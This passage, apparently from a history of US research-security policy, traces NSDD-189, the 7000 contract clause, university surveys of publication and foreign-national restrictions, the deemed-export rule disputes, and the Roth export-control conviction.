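| Most sensitive research | Classification | Classification |
| Export laws | Kept out of government-funded gray-area work, with broad exemptions elsewhere | Still available through the statutory exception |
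| Foreign researchers | Contracts may bar some from gray-area projects | No separate provision |

The panel's proposal and the directive would treat a Pentagon-funded university project on a better way to etch silicon chips differently. If the project fell in the panel's gray area, the university would accept contract restrictions but would not have to deal with export licensing. Under the directive, if the work counted as fundamental research and the Pentagon did not classify it, the contract should contain no such restrictions. But the university might need a Commerce Department license before teaching the process to a visiting Soviet engineer, unless the export regulations exempted it.

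### How scientists and their critics received it

Harold Relyea, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, had followed the dispute since 1982 for *National Security Controls and Scientific Information*, a briefing paper for Congress. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he noted in a later book, *Silencing Science*, that NSDD-189 reflected the Corson report only imperfectly. The clearest example is the directive's treatment of export law. Corson seems to have been more satisfied. In a January 1987 editorial cited by Fogleman and Viator, he judged the directive similar to the policy his panel had advocated.

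Most universities and scientific societies welcomed the directive. Branscomb called it a milestone and credited both Perle and Corson's panel, though he warned that the statutory exception "bears watching." Robert Rosenzweig, president of the Association of American Universities, expected it to give supporters of openness "an important argument on our side." He added that officials who wanted to keep information from the Russians were still in the government and very effective.

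Shattuck told the Harvard Crimson that the policy "seems to say the restrictions are over," but he knew that officials still meant to limit exports of information and was unsure whether they would focus on private companies or foreign visitors (Menn, 1985, *U.S. Reverses Policy On Research Rules*). William Carey of the AAAS applauded the exemption for fundamental research but condemned the Pentagon for continuing to exclude foreigners from some unclassified sessions (*AAAS Survey*, 1986).

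The government soon returned to the idea of sensitive unclassified information. In October 1986 John Poindexter, McFarlane's successor, issued a policy on protecting data in computer systems. He defined "sensitive" to include unclassified information whose release could harm national security or other federal interests, such as economic and agricultural ones. Physics Today's *Making waves* reported that Relyea objected to the policy's "fugitive, furtive nature" because the government had never announced it. A Pentagon official said it affected only the department's own databases and communications links. Frank Carlucci, who replaced Poindexter, withdrew the policy in March 1987.

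### Legal force

NSDD-189 is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It binds the officials who award and manage research money, but not Congress or the courts. Any president can revoke or replace it without asking Congress, and Congress can override it by law. The Council on Governmental Relations (COGR), an association of research universities, noted in 2001 that no one had revoked it. *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* (Shea, 2006) still described classification as the federal policy for limiting the spread of fundamental research results.

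A researcher would have little chance of enforcing the directive in court. It includes no right to sue, no appeal procedure and no penalty for an agency that ignores it. American courts usually treat such directives as internal management of the executive branch, unless a statute gives them further effect. Branscomb thought it was the National Security Council's job to see that export regulations followed the policy.

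If a contract officer demands a clause giving the agency the right to veto a professor's unclassified papers, the university can cite NSDD-189 in the negotiations, complain to the officer's superiors or refuse the money. It probably cannot get a judge to order the agency to remove the clause. If the government tried to punish the professor for publishing, the professor could invoke the First Amendment, which applies whether or not the directive is in force.

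### The exclusions in the export regulations

Regulations have firmer legal standing because an agency must follow its published rules until it formally changes them. The importance of the statutory exception therefore depended largely on what the Commerce and State departments wrote into the EAR and the ITAR.

Congress encouraged them in July 1985 by adding a policy statement to the Export Administration Act that committed the United States to sustaining scientists' ability to communicate their findings freely, within the law. In May 1986 the Commerce Department proposed changes to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) that defined fundamental research almost as NSDD-189 did, so that university research would normally qualify. The proposal went a long way toward closing the loophole for work under those regulations.

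But a university could lose the exemption if it accepted "specific national security controls" on a government-sponsored project. COGR and other academic groups protested that this conflicted with NSDD-189, since agencies were not supposed to impose such controls on unclassified fundamental research. A Hewlett-Packard lawyer made a similar complaint about the rule for industry, which let companies freely share unclassified fundamental research unless it was subject to "national security considerations." The department had not explained what those were.

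Agencies also needed a definition of fundamental research for their own contracts. In February 1986 the Pentagon proposed one based on its budget categories. Basic research would count as fundamental in both universities and industry, while exploratory development, the next category, would count only in universities. The Department of Energy had no single definition, and one of its security officials guessed that at least ten were in use there.

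The Commerce Department's current definition, adopted in 2016, covers research in science, engineering or mathematics if the researchers ordinarily publish and share the results and have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Technology and software from such research are outside the EAR if the researchers intend to publish them and are free to do so. A sponsor may briefly review a manuscript to protect patent rights or to remove confidential information that it supplied, but the exclusion ends if the sponsor can veto publication. A separate exclusion covers material that is already public.

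The State Department was slower to exempt fundamental research, and in 1986 Gould pointed out that the ITAR still had no explicit exemption for it. The department later added one, but it covers only research at accredited institutions of higher education in the United States. A university loses the exemption if it accepts restrictions on publication or federal funding with specific controls on access to the results. The difference between the two departments became important to space scientists in the late 1990s, when Congress moved all satellites, including research satellites, from the Commerce Department's rules to the ITAR.

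A university can usually do fundamental research with foreign colleagues and students without a license. Stanford's guidance *Fundamental Research* (2021, updated May 2025) lists three situations that can still cause problems: research done mainly outside the United States, work that gives foreigners access to ITAR-listed items or technical data, and work that requires them to use restricted information or software from another organization.

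The last two arise because the exclusions cover the results of research, but the equipment and information used to do it may still be controlled. For example, researchers at an American university might use a military-grade infrared camera to study forest fires. They can publish their measurements and discuss them with anyone, but they may need a license before giving a foreign student the camera's controlled technical manual, even if the student needs it to take the measurements.

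Privately funded research can qualify for the fundamental research exclusions in both the EAR and the ITAR, although NSDD-189 does not apply to it. If a battery company pays for a university study and leaves the researchers free to publish, the results can fall under either exclusion. If the company does the same study in its own laboratory and intends to publish, it can use the EAR exclusion but not the ITAR one. If it keeps the results as trade secrets, it can use neither.

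## Publication clauses and unclassified secrecy, 1999 to 2010

NSDD-189's exception for statutes became important to space scientists in October 1998, when Congress moved all the satellites and related items on the Commerce Department's dual-use list to the State Department's munitions list. Congress was then investigating whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets.

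### Research satellites as munitions

The State Department issued its new rules in March 1999. According to COGR's *Summary of ITAR Dilemma* (2001), the munitions list named "experimental, scientific, and research" satellites for the first time. A small university satellite built to study the upper atmosphere came under the same licensing system as weapons.

Universities could still publish what they learned from space, but they had trouble building the instruments. A physics department making a detector to fly on a company's satellite, for example, needs to know how big the detector can be, where to put the bolt holes and which connectors to use. Satellite and launch companies told universities that such information might be export-controlled, in which case the department would need a license before showing it to a foreign graduate student. At least one government agency also held that such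 a detector was itself controlled, because it was hardware and not a research result.

COGR objected, correctly, that NSDD-189 protects the conduct of research as well as the results. But the directive makes an exception for statutes, and Congress had just passed one putting satellites under arms-export law. COGR's *The Goal Protecting Fundamental Research* (2001) overstated the directive's effect by saying it had established an exclusion from export controls.

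COGR reported that professors whose work involved satellites were turning down invitations to speak abroad and refusing visits from foreign colleagues, because they could personally go to prison for breaking the rules. NASA contracts for unclassified studies of propulsion and turbulence had also included limits on access. COGR was lobbying for a change in policy and gave no counts, so its account doesn't establish how common these problems were. In 2014 the government moved most commercial and scientific satellites back to the Commerce Department's list.

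### The Rice letter

COGR wanted the new Bush administration to reaffirm NSDD-189. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, did so in a letter on November 1, 2001, seven weeks after the September 11 attacks. She was replying to Harold Brown, a former secretary of defense, who had passed on a policy council's concerns about export controls. In *Condoleezza Rice Letter on NSDD-189*, Rice (2001) called the link between the free exchange of ideas and national security "undeniable." She promised that the administration would review the export controls that affected basic research. "In the interim," NSDD-189 would remain in effect, and the administration would ensure that agencies followed it.

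The review seems to have left the directive in place, since the Pentagon was still applying the 1985 text in 2008 and 2010. Universities soon cited the letter as a plain reaffirmation and left out the condition. But Rice had announced no way to enforce the policy, and universities were already reporting that agencies were ignoring it.

### "Sensitive but unclassified"

After the attacks, officials worried that terrorists could use unclassified information, such as the layout of a public building or the methods of a laboratory that handled dangerous germs. In a March 2002 memorandum, Andrew Card, the White House chief of staff, told agencies to review how they protected information about weapons of mass destruction. The accompanying guidance also covered sensitive information that did not qualify for classification.

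Agencies labeled some information "sensitive but unclassified" or used labels of their own, such as "for official use only." The category had no common definition, and an official could often mark a document "sensitive" without meeting the requirements for classifying it.

The label also came with obligations for researchers. *Restrictions on Research Awards* (2008), a survey by COGR and the Association of American Universities (AAU), reprints a Department of Homeland Security clause warning that anything "resulting from" the award might be sensitive but unclassified. The clause gave the recipient two weeks to submit its security procedures and a nondisclosure agreement for approval. Under a General Services Administration award, project staff had to supply fingerprints and identity documents for background checks.

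One State Department grant required a university to give 45 days' notice before releasing findings that might harm the public or the agency. COGR and AAU pointed out that the clause was nearly identical to health department language that a federal court had held unconstitutional in 1991, in a case brought by Stanford. Such a clause can therefore violate the First Amendment even if a university has signed the agreement. The university negotiated a change to the State Department clause.

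### The clauses on publication and foreigners

The clause that universities reported most often was older than the attacks. They called it the "7000 clause," after its number in the Defense Department's purchasing rules, and the version they received dated from 1991. It barred contractors from releasing any unclassified information about any part of the contract, or any related program, unless the information was already public or the contracting officer had approved its release in writing. Contractors had to request approval at least 45 days before the release and put a similar requirement in every subcontract.

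This was much stricter than the advisory review the Corson panel had proposed for gray areas. It resembled the veto the Pentagon had given up in 1984, but was not limited to sensitive applied research.

Accepting the clause could also subject an otherwise exempt project to export law. *Restrictions on Research Awards*, an earlier survey by the AAU/COGR Task Force from April 2004, includes a case study of a professor doing basic research on remote sensing under a Pentagon contract. If the university agrees to the 7000 clause, the work no longer counts as fundamental research under the ITAR, and the university needs a State Department license before a foreign student can join the project or see its data.

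Other clauses restricted foreigners' participation in research or access to its results. One from the Army Research Laboratory required employment papers for each foreign participant at least two weeks before they started work, for the contracting officer to review and approve. An Air Force clause declared everything produced under the contract subject to the ITAR and required written approval before any foreigner had access to it. In the 2004 survey, no agency had put the Air Force clause in a direct award to a university, but companies had passed it on in subcontracts 13 times.

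Some offices wrote their own clauses. One from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, banned publication without written approval but exempted papers resulting from "unclassified contracted fundamental research." The universities in the survey disagreed about whether this was a restriction, because they had to decide for themselves whether their work qualified for the exemption.

### What the surveys found

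In 2003 the White House science office asked for examples of such clauses, and the universities set out to count them. A task force of 20 public and private universities recorded each restrictive clause on a web form from August 2003 to February 2004 and updated the entry as negotiations went on. The task force received 180 reports and analyzed 138, dropping those that had nothing to do with NSDD-189, such as clauses in classified contracts and in research that companies paid for themselves.

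The same 20 universities repeated the exercise from July to December 2007 with the Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of federal agencies and research institutions that tries to simplify grant administration.

| | 2003–04 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| **Clauses analyzed** | 138 | 180 |
| 7000 clause | 47 | 44 |
| Other limits on publication | 58 | 47 |
| Limits on foreign nationals | 29 | 26 |
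| Export-control clauses | not counted separately | 26 |
| Other limits on access or release | 4 | 37 |
| **Outcome** | | |
| Accepted as written | 40 | 38 |
| Accepted with new wording | 60 | 84 |
| University refused the award | 15 | 16 |
| Still unresolved | 23 | 42 |

Universities obtained new wording in 52 percent of resolved cases in the first survey and 61 percent in the second. They refused the award in about one case in eight in both surveys. The surveys did not count how often the new wording removed a restriction completely. Some universities had the 7000 clause deleted but agreed to let the agency review papers for 30 days and comment on them, which is close to what the Corson panel had recommended.

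A few universities accounted for most of the acceptances. In the first survey, 16 of the 18 acceptances of the 7000 clause came from two universities. In the second, all 11 acceptances came from three universities with secure facilities and policies allowing such work.

Negotiation was slow even when it succeeded. Of the 74 cases in the first survey with a recorded duration, 55 took more than a month, and 22 of those took more than three. In one case, a university had told its industrial partner from the start that it could not accept limits on publication or on foreigners working on the project. The Pentagon's award included both. After seven months the parties agreed on publication, but the Pentagon then insisted that no foreigners work on the project. The university was likely to give up the subcontract, which was worth millions of dollars.

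Most of the clauses came with Pentagon money, usually through a contractor. In 2007, companies with defense contracts sent universities 88 of the 180 clauses, and the Pentagon sent 23 directly. A company that had accepted the 7000 clause had to pass it on and had little reason to spend time arguing that a professor's part of the work was different.

COGR and AAU concluded that the situation had "clearly" not improved, but the figures don't show that it had become much worse. Limits on publication and on foreigners were slightly less frequent in 2007. The total rose because of export-control clauses and other restrictions, which the universities may have become better at noticing. The more convincing sign of change is that eight of the 2007 clauses were in grants and seven in cooperative agreements, whereas the first survey had found restrictions almost entirely in contracts. The government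 uses grants to support work that researchers propose for a public purpose, so it has less reason to control the results.

The surveys also don't show what share of awards the clauses affected, because nobody reported how many awards the 20 universities received in all. The counts ranged from 33 clauses at the University of Maryland in 2007 to none at Texas A&M. No one had kept comparable records before 2003, so the universities' belief that the clauses multiplied after early 2001 rests on their recollections.

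### The 2007 report and the case for a middle category

In 2005 the NSF and the National Institutes of Health asked the National Academies to examine these disputes. The Academies' committee included people who had worked in security agencies, the military and Congress. In 2006 it met university researchers and security officials at MIT, at Stanford and in Atlanta. The National Research Council published the committee's report, *Science and Security in a Post 9/11 World*, in October 2007.

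The committee defended the principles of NSDD-189 and wanted every agency to follow them in grants and contracts for university research. According to COGR and AAU, it recommended writing those principles into all federal research contracts with universities and telling companies that they did not need an agency's permission to drop restrictions from a university's subcontract. It also proposed a standing commission on science and security.

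The committee relied on the 2004 survey for evidence about the clauses, and one committee member, Julie Norris of MIT, had chaired the survey's task force. The committee's support therefore adds the judgment of former security officials to the universities' case, but not an independent count of the clauses.

When the Department of Defense revised the 7000 clause in 2013, one commenter asked it to presume that all the research it funded was fundamental unless it decided otherwise. The department replied in the *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2013) that this might be appropriate for grants, but that contract research needed restrictions because it was often applied or advanced and could produce "the seed for future defense technologies."

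The argument for letting agencies see papers before publication has some merit. Applied work for the military can reveal a weakness in a system long before anyone would classify the project, and classification would exclude foreign students and drive away the many universities that refuse secret work. An agency that can ask to see a paper first may be able to protect one detail and leave the rest open. The Corson panel had accepted much the same reasoning for its gray area.

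The difficulty with the 7000 clause was its breadth. Almost any applied research, which NSDD-189 explicitly covers, might lead to a future weapon. The clause covered "any unclassified information" about the contract and let the contracting officer decide what could be released. The Corson panel's four criteria were much narrower. COGR and AAU thought some officers added restrictions just to protect themselves, as Corson had predicted in 1983.

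### The Pentagon's memoranda of 2008 and 2010

The Academies' report led the Pentagon to set up a team to study its restrictions on university research. On June 26, 2008, John Young, the under secretary in charge of acquisition, issued the Department of Defense's *Contracted Fundamental Research* (2008), a memorandum to the armed services and defense agencies. AAU and COGR (2008) wrote that the results of their second survey had helped prompt the memorandum.

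Young told the services not to restrict the results of fundamental research unless the work was classified or a statute, regulation or executive order required it. He also told them to avoid managing such research in a way that brought it under export controls, limits on foreigners or limits on publication. He allowed rare exceptions, but the heads of the services and agencies had to review them personally. They had until July 15 to report how they would train their staff.

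To define fundamental research, Young used a 1987 Pentagon definition that, like the one proposed in 1986, was based on budget categories. Under it, applied research on a university campus counted as fundamental unless both the research was very likely to disclose either how military systems performed or manufacturing technologies "unique and critical to defense," and the contract recorded the restrictions. The Pentagon had kept a small gray area, even though NSDD-189 had none.

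Young's exception was wider than the one in the directive, which was limited to statutes. The 7000 clause was part of a federal regulation that required officers to use it whenever a contractor might handle information that "may be sensitive and inappropriate for release to the public." An officer who included it could therefore claim to be following the rules.

On May 24, 2010, Young's successor, Ashton Carter, issued another memorandum, *Fundamental Research*. Aftergood (2010), in *DoD Affirms Policy on Open Research*, found it nearly identical to Young's and saw no evident reason for it. Carter probably issued it to cover subcontracts, which were the largest source of restrictive clauses and which Young had not mentioned. He ordered the department not to restrict a subcontractor's unclassified research once the parties had agreed, and the contracting office had certified, that it was fundamental.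 Restrictions on the main contractor were not to "flow down" to the university. Program managers also had to identify fundamental research before they invited proposals, so that contracts would include the right clauses from the start.

### Whether contracting officers complied

The best evidence comes from May to December 2010, just after Carter's memorandum, when universities in the Federal Demonstration Partnership reported 61 problems with terms in companies' subcontracts under Pentagon awards (COGR 2011). Companies were still passing restrictions on to universities, but it is unclear from this count whether the clauses had become less common, because it probably covers a larger group of universities than the earlier surveys.

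COGR discussed the problem in June 2011 with Erin Fitzgerald of the Pentagon's research office. Fitzgerald said that the office had heard of few such cases, could not act on those it did not hear about, and did not control the programs where they arose. DARPA had developed training for contracting officers, which senior officers had completed but junior ones may not have received.

Contracting officers typically consulted only the department's purchasing rules, which still lacked the exemption for fundamental research. The rules required officers to pass the 7000 clause down to subcontractors whatever the research was, so an officer who followed them could go against the instructions of two under secretaries. In August 2011 AAU and COGR (2011) called the Carter memorandum's status as guidance to these officers "somewhat tenuous."

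The Pentagon put the exemption into the 7000 clause in August 2013, five years after Young's memorandum. It also cut the notice for release requests from 45 days to ten business days. But the exemption applies only if the contracting officer determines in writing that the project is fundamental research. This reverses the directive's presumption of openness, because a university that has no written determination still needs permission to publish. The Pentagon wrote that the change codified a policy its staff already followed, which is hard to reconcile with the 61 reports from 2010. The University of Texas at El Paso's compliance page *Federal Clauses that May be Problematic* still describes the clause as a problem for many universities.

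### Controlled unclassified information

On May 7, 2008, the White House ordered agencies to replace "sensitive but unclassified" and similar labels with a single one, "controlled unclassified information," and put the National Archives in charge. President Barack Obama replaced this plan with an executive order in November 2010. The order let agencies use the label only for information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy required or allowed them to protect, so an official could no longer apply it to a professor's data merely because the data seemed risky.

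The new system made labeling more consistent but gave unclassified secrecy a firmer legal basis and tighter security rules. In 2011 the Pentagon proposed strict safeguards for some unclassified information on contractors' computers. AAU and COGR replied that universities would have to keep this information on separate machines or virtual machines, connected only to restricted internal networks, much as they would for classified work. They expected many universities to turn such projects down.

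When the Pentagon issued new safeguarding rules in 2015, COGR and AAU (2015) objected that the rules did not clearly exempt fundamental research, the only kind of work many of their members did for the department. The next year, the two groups again asked for a statement that fundamental research does not involve the protected information (COGR and AAU, 2016).

The Pentagon responded in 2016 by revising the 7000 clause, but the revision caused a new problem. It stated that fundamental research "by definition cannot involve any" covered defense information, the Pentagon's term for the unclassified information protected under these rules. AAU and COGR (2017) asked for a change, because a project might use protected information as an input and still produce results that anyone could read. For example, engineers might need the Pentagon's restricted measurements of one aircraft wing to test a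 general theory of turbulence. Read literally, the clause would deny them the exemption even if their paper left those measurements out.

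## Foreign researchers in the laboratory: the deemed-export dispute and the Roth case

A university laboratory that is free to publish all its findings may still need an export license before a foreign student can help with the work. The export exclusions cover the results of research, but not the controlled manuals or confidential sponsor data that the student may need to do it.

In 1994 the Commerce Department changed its rule on deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology to foreigners inside the United States. Until then, a release counted as an export only if the person making it knew or intended that the information would leave the country. Under the new rule, any release to a foreign national counted as an export to that person's home country, unless the person was a permanent resident or belonged to a protected group such as refugees. Ten years later, government inspectors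 asked universities how they were complying.

### The inspector general's findings

Congress had required several departments' inspectors general to report every year on whether export controls were keeping sensitive technology from countries of concern, such as China and Iran. For the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Deemed Export Controls May Not Stop the Transfer of Sensitive Technology* (2004), inspectors visited nine major universities, including MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Many of the academic and federal officials they met had never considered that teaching a foreigner to use a laboratory machine might be a deemed export. Others had considered it but thought the exemption for fundamental research covered such teaching, though the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that runs the EAR, told the inspectors that it did not.

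The inspectors' main example was the fermenter, a tank for growing microbes. The EAR control the technology for fermenters of 20 liters or more because they can be used to make biological weapons. Two of the nine universities had fermenters of 250 and 300 liters in facilities usually open to any student, researcher or employee. A foreign student might need a license to learn how to use such a tank, even though the student could publish the results of an experiment done in it.

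The EAR defined "use" as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul *and* refurbishing. Some senior licensing officials took the "and" to mean that a license was necessary only if the foreigner received information on all six activities. The inspectors objected that this reading made control almost impossible, because hardly anyone does all six. They recommended changing the definition, and senior bureau officials agreed that "and/or" was the better interpretation.

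They also wanted license requirements to depend on a person's country of birth. Under the bureau's policy, an Iranian who had become a Canadian citizen counted as Canadian and could usually see controlled technology without a license.

The inspectors were also uneasy about the exemption for fundamental research. A project qualified if the researchers intended to publish, but anyone could claim that intention and drop it later. Nobody they met in government or universities could clearly separate basic or applied research from development. In practice, people asked only whether publication was restricted.

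These were weaknesses in the rules, not known losses of technology. In fiscal year 2003 the bureau handled 846 deemed-export license applications, approving 777 and rejecting nine. Four companies filed more than 60 percent of the applications. The figures could mean that universities seldom needed licenses or that they did not know when to apply.

### The proposal and its withdrawal

On March 28, 2005, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision and Clarification of Deemed Export Related Regulatory Requirements* invited comments on the inspectors' ideas. It was an advance notice, a step before formally proposing a rule. Besides changing "and" to "or" and using country of birth to determine license requirements, the bureau would have revised its guidance on foreign graduate students. The guidance said that a student needed no license to work in a laboratory if the research was fundamental.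 The revision would have added that a license might be necessary if the student needed controlled technology to use the equipment.

In the Council on Governmental Relations' *Summary of University Concerns with Commerce IG Report* (2004), COGR and the AAU had already called the inspectors' recommendations a cause of "grave concern." The bureau received 311 comments, including submissions from 88 academic institutions, and summarized them in the Federal Register (2006).

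The universities objected mainly that, with "or" in the definition, a foreign student who merely operated a controlled instrument could need a license. They expected this to erode or abolish the exemption for fundamental research in academic laboratories. Many commenters also thought it unfair to judge people by their birthplace, since becoming a citizen of another country shows a choice of allegiance. Companies feared that doing so would break anti-discrimination laws. Several commenters pointed out that the inspectors had found no illegal transfer of "use" technology.

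Many comments gave the number of foreigners in an organization but generally did not say how many items there had controlled "use" technology, so the bureau could not tell how many new licenses the change would require. Some companies expected the change to have little effect because they already read "and" as "or."

The bureau withdrew the proposal on May 31, 2006. It kept citizenship or permanent residency as the test and confirmed that all six activities in the definition had to be present. The definition came from Cold War concerns about copying. Someone who could only run a machine probably could not reproduce it, but someone who also knew how to install, repair and overhaul it might. This reasoning is close to the Bucy report's argument that controls should protect know-how.

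But the bureau agreed with the inspectors on the legal question. It distinguished the product of fundamental research, such as a paper, from the conduct of the research. The EAR did not cover the paper, but a laboratory might still need a license if a foreigner received controlled technology while doing the research.

Universities had complained that this conflicted with NSDD-189. The bureau replied that the directive also separated the product of research from its conduct. This is unconvincing, because the directive bars restrictions on the "conduct or reporting" of unclassified fundamental research. The bureau had a much better argument in the directive's exception for statutes. It relied on the Export Administration Act and on the emergency-powers law that presidents had used to keep the EAR in force since the Act expired in 2001. The universities had avoided most of the new licenses,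 but they had not established that NSDD-189 protected them from license requirements of this kind.

### The Deemed Export Advisory Committee

Nine days before withdrawing the proposal, the bureau announced a committee to review the whole policy, in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Advisory Committee and Clarification of Deemed Export-Related Regulatory Requirements* (2006). Norman Augustine, a former chief executive of the defense company Lockheed Martin, led the committee. Its members included university administrators, executives and a former deputy director of the CIA.

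In December 2007, the Deemed Export Advisory Committee unanimously called for a new approach in its report, *The Deemed Export Rule in the Era of Globalization*. It concluded that the existing system "no longer effectively serves its intended purpose." The United States was the only country that licensed deemed exports, and an adversary could get most scientific knowledge elsewhere. The committee wanted "high walls" around a few technologies with significant military uses, an image Corson had used in a magazine article a few months after his panel's 1982 report.

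The committee also found that the government received about 900 license applications a year and had rejected only 24 in the most recent five years. Only one deemed-export violation had ever gone to trial. The committee criticized the six-part definition of "use" because two people working together could each learn three of the activities without a license and then share what they knew.

It proposed that officials stop distinguishing between research results and knowledge about equipment, and instead ask seven questions about each case. They would start with the person's probable loyalty, judged by birthplace, past residences and activities as well as citizenship. They would then ask whether the information was classified, whether its military use was truly significant, whether it was available elsewhere and, only fifth, whether the work was fundamental research.

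Universities would benefit from the committee's plan because the government would control fewer technologies, but it would also examine people more closely and could turn a student away over ties to a country of concern before anyone considered the research. The committee recognized the risk of replacing rules that universities had learned to work with. If the government did not adopt the plan, the committee wanted to keep both the "and" and the existing exemption for fundamental research.

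The bureau completed its review of the recommendations in February 2008 and began consulting other agencies, according to Physics Today's *Deemed export controls expected to be eased*. That month, 12 business organizations questioned whether the recommendations were practical, in the National Foreign Trade Council's *NFTC and CEE Critical of Advisory Committee Report on Deemed Exports* (2008). The central changes were not adopted, and eight years later the bureau still used a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency and still separated results from what goes into producing them.

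### The 2016 rule on research inputs

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) rewrote the EAR's definition of fundamental research, it added a note on inputs, under which the exemption does not apply to controlled technology or software "released to conduct fundamental research." Six commenters had complained that an earlier version of the note arbitrarily narrowed the conduct of research under NSDD-189. The bureau simplified the wording but kept the exclusion.

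Another commenter argued that classification was the only way the government could restrict research it funded. The bureau called this "incorrect" because it could also control unclassified technology under the EAR. This answer is consistent with the directive's exception for statutes, but it shows how far the exception had limited the policy of either classifying research or leaving it open.

The bureau also clarified two rules in ways that help laboratories. A foreigner's inspection of equipment counts as a release only if it reveals controlled technology, so a brief look at a machine may not count. Researchers doing fundamental research can also receive unpublished data if the sender intends to make it public. A professor can therefore usually give a foreign student a colleague's draft paper, but may need a license to share a company's confidential design file.

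### The Air Force contract

While the Commerce Department was considering comments on its 2005 proposal, a Chinese graduate student at the University of Tennessee was working on an Air Force drone project. The student's professor, J. Reece Roth, later went to prison over the student's involvement. The case came under the ITAR, which are stricter than the EAR.

Roth was an electrical engineer and an expert on plasma, or electrically charged gas. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set out the facts of the case in *United States v. Roth* (2011). In October 2003 the Air Force asked for proposals to develop plasma actuators, devices that could control the flight of small military drones by changing the flow of air. In May 2004 it gave the contract to Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a Knoxville company. Roth, who owned a minority share of the company, worked on the project as a consultant.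 Daniel Sherman, one of the company's principals, was his former student.

The first phase was to design the actuators, and the second was to test them in a wind tunnel and then on a nonmilitary aircraft. Roth signed a subcontract acknowledging that the second phase was subject to export controls. Both the contract and the subcontract barred foreign nationals from the project.

Roth nevertheless proposed two graduate assistants for the second phase: Truman Bonds, an American, and Xin Dai, a Chinese citizen. After Sherman objected to Dai, he and Roth agreed that Bonds would handle the controlled data at the company while Dai worked at the university without it. The separation failed, and Dai eventually got access to the project's weekly reports. Dai also worked with the Force Stand, a device built to test the actuators. The team installed the device in both laboratories in the fall of 2005,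 and an Iranian student, Sirous Nourgostar, had access to it several times.

When Dai was close to finishing his doctorate, Roth wanted Nourgostar to replace him. Sherman resisted, so Roth went to the university's administrators. He told Robin Witherspoon, the university's export-control officer, that the project was military but its subject was in the public domain. She concluded that the data was controlled and told Roth so by email and telephone. The university took Dai off the project. Witherspoon also warned Roth not to take anything from the second phase on a trip to China, and Sherman got Roth to agree not to take any project data.

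Roth left for China on May 16, 2006, to lecture at universities. He carried a printed weekly report, other project reports on a flash drive, and a laptop holding a proposal to DARPA that included controlled information from Boeing. Nobody opened the electronic files during the trip. But Roth had Dai email him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's address.

That same month the FBI and Air Force investigators opened a joint inquiry, according to Kidwell, in *University professor is Arms Control Act violator*.

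### The conviction and appeal

A grand jury indicted Roth on May 20, 2008. That September, a jury convicted him on all 17 counts: one of conspiracy, 15 of exporting defense articles and services without a license, and one of wire fraud. The fraud count was for depriving the university of his honest services, according to the Justice Department's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*. The judge sentenced Roth, then 72, to 48 months in prison and two years of supervised release. The sentencing was in July 2009, according to JD Supra's *Prison Time and Export Controls*.

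On appeal, Roth argued that the data and the Force Stand were not defense articles, because the project called for tests on a commercial aircraft before any military one. The Sixth Circuit rejected this argument on January 5, 2011, holding that the ITAR cover every stage of a project whose final goal is a military drone.

Roth also argued that the government should have had to prove he knew the items were on the munitions list. The court held that he only had to know that his conduct was unlawful. This standard still leaves some protection for honest mistakes. The trial judge had told the jury that someone who believed in good faith that their conduct was legal had not acted willfully, but the warnings from Sherman and Witherspoon made it hard for Roth to claim such a belief. He raised the question of willfulness again in a petition to the Supreme Court, which Export Law Blog described as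 "pretty much the end of the road" for him.

In the Roth case, the government did not have to show that China or Iran had gained anything. In the Corson panel's terms, it proved that information had reached foreigners, but not that anyone had used it to build a better weapon.

### Why the exclusion did not protect Roth

The appeals court never discussed the exclusion for fundamental research. In the events the court described, Roth came closest to invoking the exclusion when he claimed that the subject was in the public domain. But the facts the court set out show why the exclusion would have failed.

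A fundamental-research defense would have failed first because of the contract. Research loses the ITAR exclusion when the researcher accepts specific federal controls on access, and Roth had signed a subcontract that acknowledged export controls and barred foreigners from the work. Believing the subject was harmless did not entitle him to treat the project as open research.

Some of the work also fell outside the ITAR exclusion, which covers research at universities, because it was done at a company, Atmospheric Glow Technologies. Roth's campus laboratory did part of the project, but that did not make the company's reports university research.

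The material also went beyond the published science. The weekly reports contained new data from a weapons project, and the DARPA proposal was marked as proprietary and export-controlled on all but one page. Roth was right that much of the science was public, and he and Sherman had written a paper on how plasma affects airflow, but publishing the general principle of a device does not make every later measurement public.

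The Force Stand was equipment, so the exclusion for research information did not cover it. The dispute over "and" and "or" concerned the EAR, so it would not have helped Roth either. The ITAR define technical data as information required for the design, operation, repair, testing, maintenance "or" modification of a defense article, among other activities, so teaching a student only to operate the stand could convey technical data.

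NSDD-189 did not exempt researchers from these rules, because it leaves statutes such as the Arms Export Control Act in force. The Corson panel had proposed not applying the ITAR to government-funded gray-area work. Under that proposal, a professor who ignored a contract's ban on foreigners would have risked losing the contract, but not going to prison.

### Changing the facts

Suppose the National Science Foundation had paid Roth's university laboratory to study how plasma changes airflow over a flat plate, with no weapon planned and no limits on publication or participation. Dai and Nourgostar could have worked on the experiment and seen all its results without a license, and Roth could have discussed the results in China. Even with the Air Force project, he was free to give lectures in China based on published work.

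Under the bureau's 2006 reading, Dai would not have needed a license to learn to operate a machine tool controlled under the EAR in the same open study. He would have needed one if the laboratory had taught him all six activities and exports of that technology to China required a license. For a device on the munitions list, he might have needed a license just to learn to operate it.

Now suppose Boeing lends the laboratory confidential, export-controlled measurements of a wing. Under the EAR, the laboratory's results can still count as fundamental research even if Boeing checks the draft paper to make sure it does not reveal the measurements. But the measurements remain controlled, so Dai might need a license to see them. The professor could have another student handle that data and give Dai only the publishable results.

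Restrictions on the research team are harder to judge. Under the current EAR, a general reminder in a contract that export laws apply does not affect whether research qualifies as fundamental, but a ban on foreign participants is a specific national security control. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the results can still qualify if the university has satisfied the government's controls and is free to publish. Some institutions are more cautious. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, for example, tells its staff in *Fundamental Research Exclusion* that they cannot use the exclusion if they have accepted any citizenship limits on who may join the team.

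Whether export rules apply can depend as much on a student's legal status as on the research. If Dai had been a permanent resident of the United States, showing him the data in Knoxville would not have been an export, although the contract might still have barred him from the project. Roth would still have needed a license to carry the reports to China.

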